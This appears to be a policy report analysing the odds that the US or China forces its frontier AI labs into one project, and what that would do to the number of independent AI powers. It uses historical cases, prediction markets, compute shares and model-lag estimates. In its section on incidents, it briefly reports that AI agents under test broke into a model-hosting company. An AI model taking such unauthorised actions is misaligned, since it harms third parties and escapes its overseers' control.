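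| CRRC, 2015 | Price-cutting abroad | State votes in both companies | The state | Yes |
| Intel, 2025 | Unpaid chip subsidies | Purchase of shares | Intel's board | No |
| Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | Refusal of military terms | Purchasing ban | Anthropic | No |
| Fable 5 order, 2026 | Reported gap in safeguards | Export controls | Anthropic, within the order | No |
| DeepSeek's funding, 2026 | Cost of chips | State investment | Liang Wenfeng | No |

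Rival companies ended up under one management in four of these eleven cases: Conrail, ULA, ICL and CRRC. The railways were bankrupt, the rocket makers had too little work, the British computer makers were too small to face IBM alone, and the Chinese train makers already belonged to the state. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, none was growing fast on private money. When companies could fund themselves, governments mostly settled for grants, shares, orders or bans. The cases are not a random sample, so the four-in-eleven rate doesn't give the odds of an AI merger.

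No government in the table closed some companies to strengthen another, as the president does with the Defense Production Act in one ending of *AI 2027*. The LessWrong post *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* says this would suit OpenAI very well. If so, the leading lab might lobby for a merger that its competitors would fight.

### Published forecasts

*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, reports the closest thing to a published estimate of a merger. It comes from a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. Participants were asked to assume that someone in the United States builds, by the end of 2035, the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. On average they gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build it, meaning that the government decides when training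 starts and stops and gets the finished model.

They gave a 14% chance to one form of such a project, a consortium in which the government coordinates several labs. Under Anderson-Samways and Delaney's definition, this "can include consolidating multiple labs into a single unified entity", but it can also be looser, with two labs building one model for the government while they continue to train others separately. A full merger is therefore presumably less likely than 14%. But the figure excludes any merger that happens after the first such system exists, and three participants thought officials were more likely to acquire an AI system once somebody had built it.

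Four participants favoured the consortium because they thought the US government would not want to pick a winner. One mentioned OpenAI's old promise that if a safety-minded project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. Others doubted that rivals could work together or that officials could organise a consortium in time.

The participants were very unsure. Their average 90% range for a government-led project ran from 11% to 61%, and hearing each other's arguments barely changed their estimates. In the historical record they saw, governments had led 78% of very expensive American projects but only 23% of important AI models, and none of the 35 cases involved nationalizing a company partway through.

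Most other forecasts come from Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions, and Manifold, where people bet play money. Of the questions found on the two sites, only Manifold's *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"* includes a forced merger in its rules. In April 2026 seven traders put the chance at 42% by 2027 and 77% by 2030. The question would resolve yes if several smaller labs were merged, if one lab worth over $10 billion were nationalized, or if $10 billion of public money went into a single AI project. One trader commented that $10 billion is now nothing. The 77% is therefore mostly a forecast about spending by either the US or China.

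Traders on Manifold have raised their odds that a top American AI lab will be nationalized by 2030. They gave it a 42% chance in January 2025, according to the related markets listed under *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized*, and a 65% chance by mid-June 2026, when *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* (2023) had 39 forecasters. Just before the later estimate, Trump had talked about taking stakes in the labs, and his officials had cut foreigners off from Fable 5. A republished listing of the market showed no rule for what counts as nationalization, so some traders may have been betting on events like these.

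Estimates of the chance of nationalization depend heavily on how the term is defined. In October 2025, Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* showed a 40% chance of "hard" nationalization of any frontier company and 75% for "soft", though only two people had answered. Manifold's matching question, *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, includes majority ownership by the federal government in its test for hard nationalization. The government could meet that test by buying one lab, without merging it with any other.

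Forecasts of a crash programme vary just as much:

- Manifold's *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* stood at 35% in January 2025, with 42 traders. Its rule follows Aschenbrenner and requires at least 200 core researchers to move to a secure site. They could all come from one lab.
- Anthony (2020), in *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?*, asked Metaculus users for a date. In October 2025 the estimate of 89 forecasters was November 22, 2027. An older copy of the question, Metaculus' *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?*, had a median in 2029, with the middle half of the forecast running from 2026 to 2044.
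- Manifold's *U.S. Congress approves funding for Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* stood at 5% in May 2025, with 13 traders. Congress would have had to approve at least $50 billion to $100 billion by the end of June, and it did not.

In December 2024, 69 people on Metaculus gave a 12% chance that a nationalized organisation would develop the first AGI (*Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*). This is much lower than the 65% on Manifold, but the two forecasts need not conflict, because the government could nationalize a lab that loses the race to AGI, or one that has already won it.

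Analysts who don't give numbers mostly expect something short of a merger. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a new Manhattan Project unrealistic for an industry with more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants. The Cairo Review compares the likely outcome to the American defence industry, in which companies stay private but depend on the state. But it also cites a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and interprets this as early contingency planning.

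### Multiplying the steps

In this section, a merger means that the US government puts at least two American frontier labs under one command by the end of 2030. That would require several things to happen in turn. The percentages below are illustrative and are not based on data.

| Step | Chance, given the steps above it | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| A severe shock, or a belief that China has taken the lead | 60% | 60% |
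| Officials decide to control training directly | 25% | 15% |
| They choose one project over several | 40% | 6% |
| The plan survives the courts, Congress and the budget | 50% | 3% |
| The labs' staff and training really combine | 60% | 1.8% |

Four of the five steps each have a chance of 40% or more, but the chance that all five happen is below 2%. The second step, in which officials respond to a shock by taking direct control, matters most because it is the least likely. If it were certain, the chance of a merger would rise to 7.2%, compared with only 3% if the shock itself were certain. Anyone who expects a merger therefore has to explain why officials would go beyond inspections, licences and export orders, which they can use much faster.

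The steps are not independent, so multiplying the percentages works only if each one assumes that all the steps above it have happened, which people find hard to do. A president who had just taken control of the labs after a catastrophe would face friendlier judges and a more generous Congress than one acting in a quiet year. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster so bad that the chances of the other four steps rise to 60%, 70%, 80% and 70%. The chance of a merger by that path alone is 2.4%, which is more than the whole product in the table. Most of the risk may therefore lie in a few extreme situations, which are easy to miss when each step is given an average probability.

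The table also covers only one route to a merger. Two failing labs could end up in one company without any security shock, or officials could cut off some labs' chip supply without planning to merge them. These routes would add to the table's estimate. But a reader who thinks Washington will always want several suppliers could lower the probability of the third step to 10%, and the product would fall below half a percent.

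### After the November 2026 elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. The new Congress meets in January 2027 and will share power with Trump for two years.

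A president probably cannot merge unwilling labs under existing law, so a forced merger would need a new law, which Trump could veto. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted yes, supporters would be 11 votes short in the Senate and 31 short in the House.

The incoming majority does not seem to want a merger. Its members have promised to investigate AI companies, Nvidia and the White House's ties to the industry. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill that would add incident reports and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A Congress that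 passed that bill would have little reason to create an organisation meant to build superintelligence. Democrats might also hesitate to fund a single national lab whose director Trump would choose.

Trump opposes binding rules and any deliberate slowing of AI, so a merger for the sake of caution is very unlikely while he is president. His views are much less of an obstacle if advisers present a merger as the way to beat China, since he has already compared one federal AI programme to the Manhattan Project. He is also willing to interfere in a company's affairs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 after a scandal over his relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The board said it did not intend to bring him back, but reinstated him within a week after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. Making two rival labs work for one director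 would be far harder than reinstating a popular founder.

### Incidents and appeals from the labs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's incident report. Wiblin thinks this attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned of extinction, did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action. He expects it would take another event at least as shocking to change Trump's mind or produce a majority big enough to override him.

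On November 30 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to last for decades. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint from Axios, the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. A model that could break encryption in practice would fit one of four triggers that, according to the Cairo Review, could push the US government towards direct control. The others are a training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a Chinese breakthrough.

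A shock may not lead to a merger, though. Wiblin expects that after a bad enough disaster people would rally around a simple demand, "ban superintelligence", and might want the government to obstruct the companies. Those voters would probably also dislike a state laboratory doing the same work. A Chinese breakthrough would be much more likely to produce a national project, because stopping would look like surrender.

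Lab leaders are asking for government involvement that assumes there are several labs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside each company and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next. The government could block unsafe models. Amodei rejected a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with labs proving their safeguards before each new threshold.

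If Congress passed such rules and the labs obeyed them, officials could stop training at every lab at once, which would weaken one of the better arguments for a merger. If the rules failed, the government would already have staff inside every lab and the legal power to halt training, so a takeover would be easier to organise. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objects that only very large companies could afford to comply, which he calls regulatory capture. If he is right, the rules would drive out small labs even without a merger.

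### Investors and researchers

Public share sales make the labs harder to merge by force. Anthropic's new shareholders can sue, and the largest labs are too expensive to buy with any ordinary budget.

A fall in the market could turn this obstacle into an opportunity. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that the US government should take over the two companies if investors abandon them. Anthropic's spending commitments show why investors might do so. *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup* (Day, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to the company, compares its $81.3 billion share sale with about $900 billion of promised spending. The $900 billion figure needs better evidence, but even the known contracts with Google and Amazon would be a heavy burden if sales stopped growing.

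A rescue is the route to a merger that best fits the older cases. Two insolvent labs would look much more like the railways that became Conrail than like today's OpenAI and Anthropic. The government could buy them cheaply, creditors would welcome a deal, and officials would see no point in paying for two sets of training runs. Schneier and Sanders want public ownership, not a single lab, as does the journalist Spencer Ackerman in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026).

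Researchers could spoil any of these plans by leaving. Participants in the forecasting workshop suggested that staff might resign in protest or move to a foreign competitor. Their decision would depend heavily on the merger's stated purpose. Axios found many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic who think their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be released safely, and some who want to stop training new ones. These employees would be the first to leave if the merger aimed to speed up the work, though a few might stay if it aimed to slow it down.

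### China's odds

No published forecast found for this subject gives separate odds for a Chinese merger. The same five steps apply, but different ones are difficult. Beijing could probably overcome legal and budgetary objections quickly, and it already steers private labs in ways Washington cannot. It has less reason to choose one project over several, since competition keeps prices low and having several projects protects it if one fails. Merging the labs in practice would also be difficult if founders such as Liang Wenfeng refused to cooperate. The Cairo Review describes Beijing's likely course as a "strategic exoskeleton" around the industry, with the companies still operating inside it.

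American policy could change this by making chips scarcer. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted shipments to China of the H200, the main chip among them. In November the department restricted Chinese developers' use of chips in foreign data centres. Members of both parties want to add tougher limits to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them.

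If Chinese labs lost all these sources at once, officials would have a stronger case for pooling the remaining chips. They might still ration the chips among several labs, or let the weakest labs stop training. An American merger would add to the pressure to merge if Beijing saw it as the start of a race, so the odds for the two countries are linked.

### Signs to watch

| Step | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
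|---|---|---|
| Shock | An AI attack that cuts off services people use; good evidence of a Chinese lead | A long period without serious incidents |
| Direct control | Officials in the labs who can stop training | An audit law that the labs obey |
| One project | Chips reserved for one lab; a joint training run | Similar contracts for several labs |
| Law and money | A revived power to requisition property; tens of billions of dollars for one project | A lapse of the DPA; court rulings against broad use of it |
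| Integration | One director allocating several labs' chips | Mass resignations and new start-ups |

One of these signs could appear soon, because the Defense Production Act's main powers expire on December 11 unless Congress renews them. In China, the clearest sign would be an order for state phone companies to reserve their chips for a single model. Conditions on DeepSeek's stock-market listing could also matter, especially if regulators demanded voting rights or a say in its training.

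The odds of a merger would change little if the government took 5% of every lab, named more national champions or announced a $10 billion AI programme, because each lab would still decide what to train. An order to move one lab's chips to another would be far stronger evidence, even if officials never used the word "merger".

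## Whether mergers would leave fewer independent powers

If the US or Chinese government merged its country's labs, the world would have fewer AI companies but not necessarily fewer independent powers with advanced AI. For example, if seven labs all obey two governments, merging them within each country leaves the number of independent powers at two. The effect also depends on what rival states, allies and researchers who leave do afterwards.

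### The effective number of powers

The effective number accounts for each holder's size, whereas a plain count gives a lab with 1% of the world's chips the same weight as one with 50%. Political scientists use it to count the parties in a parliament, and competition regulators use a closely related measure of market concentration. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the holders' shares. Four holders with 25% each give an effective number of 4, while one holder with 97% and three with 1% each give 1.06.

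Suppose four American labs have 30%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the world's AI compute, and three Chinese labs have 10%, 8% and 7%. The squares of these shares add up to 0.1838, so the effective number of labs, which is 1 divided by that sum, is 5.4. If the American labs merge, their combined 75% share raises the sum to 0.5838, and the effective number falls to 1.7.

| Situation | Number by company | Number by state | Largest American project against largest Chinese |
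|---|---|---|---|
| Seven separate labs | 5.4 | 1.6 | 3 to 1 |
| Only the American labs merge | 1.7 | 1.6 | 7.5 to 1 |
| Only the Chinese labs merge | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Both groups merge | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3 to 1 |

Whether the American merger reduced the number of independent powers depends on whether the companies or the state was in charge before it. The merger removed more than two-thirds of the world's independent powers if each company counted as one, and none if only states did.

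The effective number also misses changes in the American advantage over the largest Chinese project, which the last column shows. When China responds to an American merger with its own, the effective number by company falls only from 1.7 to 1.6, but the American advantage drops from 7.5:1 back to 3:1. A second merger can therefore help preserve a second pole.

### Why compute is a rough measure

Compute limits what a lab can train, and outsiders can estimate it, so people often use it as a proxy for power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If only those two countries are counted, the effective number of states is 1.3. If the remaining 18% is spread across many small countries and they are counted too, it is 1.9.

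Those shares give the United States about seven times China's compute, but other estimates differ. An older Epoch AI estimate, which covered clusters of AI chips in May 2025, implies five times. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the ratio at roughly 16 to one.

Owning chips is also different from using them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the compute they use. A count of independent powers by owner would therefore include Oracle and leave out Anthropic. A count by user would overstate Anthropic's independence, because in 2026 it agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre built by its competitor xAI.

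China's share is especially uncertain. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, but its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented servers and fly home with it. Chips abroad can strengthen a Chinese lab, but Washington can cut off access to them more easily than to chips in China.

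A measure of power based on compute would understate Taiwan's, giving it almost no weight even though it could delay every frontier lab in the world. Taiwan holds little of the world's AI compute, yet one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Taiwan is unlikely to use that power against Washington because it depends on American protection.

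### Labs that can refuse their government

The table's column for companies assumes that every lab can act alone, while the column for states assumes that none can. Events in 2026 suggest that American labs are somewhere in between.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February and still prospered, but in June it obeyed a Commerce Department order that it disagreed with. It was therefore independent of Washington in deciding what to sell to the military, but not in deciding whom to serve abroad. The United States has five potential independent powers for the first kind of decision and one for the second.

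A lab might escape its government by moving abroad, but it would have trouble taking its chips. Most AI compute is in the United States, and the US government can restrict exports of both chips and models. China ordered Meta to give up Manus even though Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore.

The power to withhold a model matters too. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute, but it did so at the White House's request. A lab that withheld its best model from its own government during a war would show much more independence, though the president might use the Defense Production Act to overrule it.

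A Chinese merger would probably remove less independence than an American one, because Chinese labs have less room to defy an order aimed at them, as Ant's cancelled share sale showed.

Having several labs does not always make it harder for a government to get what it wants. Suppose officials make an improper request and each of four labs has an independent 50% chance of refusing. All four would refuse only about 6% of the time, so the government would nearly always find a supplier, as the Pentagon did when it turned to OpenAI. A merged lab whose director was equally likely to refuse would do so half the time, but the government would probably choose that director. With four labs, any that refused would also keep comparable models, which they could use to expose or resist what the others had helped to do.

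### How far behind China and open models are

A second country counts as an independent power only if its AI is good enough, and testers disagree about how good China's is. Most measure the gap as the time since an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model does now. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, every leading model since 2023 has been American. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests, two of them private. Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, and its *Open-weight models* includes a separate comparison of hacking skills.

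| Follower | Source | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Chinese models | 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | 6.5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own tests, as read by CAISI | April 2026 | About 2 months |
| Open-weight models | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
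| Open-weight models, hacking | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, while CAISI fixed its list in advance. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, notes that a few tests have a huge effect on CAISI's overall score, including a private one that CAISI wrote. It also criticises both CAISI and Epoch for testing models in simple set-ups instead of the coding programs in which developers train them. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost half, perhaps because developers prepare their models for them. It adds that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which would make the gap look too large.

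Scores given as percentages are harder to interpret. The Next Web (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index found a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026. The figure compares ratings of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where people choose the better of two answers. The zero point of these ratings is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to both would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing either model. The 39-point difference is more informative. If Arena's ratings follow the usual chess formula, people prefer the American model to the Chinese one about 56% of the time.

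CAISI's ratings use a similar scale but are based on solved tasks instead of votes. DeepSeek V4 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 460 points, which means that on a task DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. Chinese models may be nearly as pleasant to use as American ones but much worse at the hardest work.

The arguments over Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July fit this pattern. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing websites and other software that users see. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published the same month, found K3 well below the frontier at hacking. A government that cares mostly about military power would give more weight to the hacking result.

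A follower that is four months behind may also need more than four months to catch up. Epoch's average gap for open models was 8 points on its index. OpenAI took over eight months to gain about that much, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag might grow to nine months because of export controls and an American crackdown on copying.

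### A lead that grows into a single pole

A merger could widen one country's lead so much that no other power mattered. Figures from 80,000 Hours allow a rough estimate of how much pooling chips would add to that lead. Researchers it cites think that China's shortage of compute alone should put it 13 months behind. A compute advantage of 16:1 is four doublings, so each doubling would be worth a little over three months. In the invented example, the American merger raises the advantage over the largest Chinese lab from 3:1 to 7.5:1. That is 1.3 doublings, which would add about four months to the lead.

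The real lag is only about half of the 13 months because Chinese labs also learn from American models through distillation, which means asking a stronger model millions of questions and training their own models on the answers. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of doing this with Claude, exchanging more than 151 million messages in three months. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that distillation closes roughly half the gap, according to 80,000 Hours. If a merged project kept its best models to itself, China might fall behind by another six months or so. On these numbers, secrecy would do more than pooled chips to create a single dominant power, and Washington could order secrecy without a merger.

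The estimate applies a rule about countries to individual labs, and that rule may not hold for countries or for labs. A merged project also could not use all its chips for training unless it stopped serving the current customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The importance of an extra ten months depends on how fast AI progresses. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that America's advantage in chips would probably be decisive if AI began to improve itself quickly in the next few years. It accepts that China would be in a strong position if this happened only in the 2030s, when China may have its own supply of chips. Anthropic has argued that tighter controls could preserve America's advantage to 2028. It competes with Chinese labs, so it would benefit commercially from the controls it recommends.

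### Beijing's answer

Hadshar and Davidson expect China to respond to an American merger, and pooling its own labs would be an obvious way to do so. In the table, this brings the American advantage back to 3 to 1. China might also merge its labs first. If the American labs stayed separate, the merged Chinese lab could have 25% of the world's compute, close to the 30% held by the largest American lab.

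Compute estimates make that step look less dramatic but still possible. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. China's total is around 10%. If every Chinese company gave its AI chips to the combined lab, the lab might roughly match OpenAI, but no chips would be left to run shopping sites, banks or the models that people already use.

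Merging its labs would also not increase China's supply of new chips, so its share of AI compute could still decline. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if China smuggled in ten times as much memory as it can make for itself in 2028, Huawei's output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

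China could also lose an advantage by merging its labs. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier champions with dozens of Chinese labs that can each upset the market in turn. If Gul is right, China's strength lies partly in Washington not knowing which lab will matter next. A merger would give up that advantage in exchange for a better chance at one very large training run.

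### New labs from old staff

Researchers who dislike a merger can leave and start a new lab, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI. One new lab would hardly affect the effective number. If it took 2% of the world's compute from the merged American project in the example, the number would rise from 1.7 to 1.8. Five such labs would raise it to 2.2.

New labs would need to rent chips. Epoch estimates that the five best-supplied American labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which left a large market outside them. That market may not last. In Epoch's illustration, two leading labs start with a combined 20% of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the world total, and reach about 80% within five years. Ordinary competition could therefore close the market to newcomers even without a government merger.

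Officials could close the opening for new labs sooner by reserving chips for the merged project, which would leave newcomers with less of a chance than SpaceX had in rockets. Founders who moved abroad might find chips there, but they would add an independent power only if their new host country left them alone.

### Followers with open models

Published model weights let a country or company stay within a few months of the frontier without training anything itself. In an Epoch test reported in October 2026, Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A merged American project could not easily stop a country with that model from finding software flaws.

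But followers depend on someone continuing to publish open models, and the best ones are mostly Chinese. CAISI (2026) thought Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable when it came out, and GLM-5.3 later led Epoch's hacking index for open models. China's labs publish separately, so if one stops, users can switch to another. If the labs merged, a single director could end the supply of new Chinese models. For Brazil or Indonesia, a Chinese merger might therefore matter more than an American one.

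Open models might also get worse after an American merger. If distillation accounts for half of China's progress in closing the gap, the published Chinese models contain a good deal of American work. Trailing labs would eventually lose access to such work if the merged project stopped serving the public.

### Allies that build their own

Allies shut out of an American project could pool their compute, much as Britain built its own atomic bomb after Congress stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 Europe will have about 5% of the world's AI compute, China 15%, and other countries outside the United States 11%, which leaves about 69% for the United States. An alliance of Europe, Canada, Japan and South Korea might come close to China's share if the United States kept selling it chips.

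The effective number is a poor measure of such an alliance. Suppose the United States has 70% of the world's compute, China 15% and five allies 3% each. The effective number of states is 1.93. If the allies pool their chips, it falls to 1.87, because five holders have become one. But if building a frontier model takes 10% of the world's compute, the allies can build one together and not alone. Pooling then raises the number of powers able to build one from two to three, even though the effective number falls.

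Even so, the alliance would count as a pole only if it could keep getting chips without American permission.

### One pole, two or more

A merger would leave only one independent power if the merged country's lead kept growing after others had responded. An American project could probably achieve this only if it kept China from obtaining its models or renting chips, kept allies dependent, and reached self-improving AI while China was still short of chips. Even then, the remaining power might be the project's leaders rather than the US government, if those leaders controlled systems that no official could check or replace.

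Two independent powers, the United States and China, would remain if China stayed within several months of the frontier and each government could overrule its own labs. The export order to Anthropic and Beijing's reversal of the Manus sale suggest that both governments already have much of that control. Where they do, merging the labs changes how each power works and how fast it moves, but not the number of powers. China could remain the second power without merging its labs, as long as one of them could get enough chips.

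Having more than two independent powers would require either labs that can defy their own governments or a third group of countries with a secure supply of chips. In late 2026 the American labs partly met the first condition, since they could turn down a government contract and survive. A merger would remove that freedom even if the gap between American and Chinese models stayed the same. No group of allies yet had a secure chip supply, and a merger that shut them out would give them a stronger reason to seek one.
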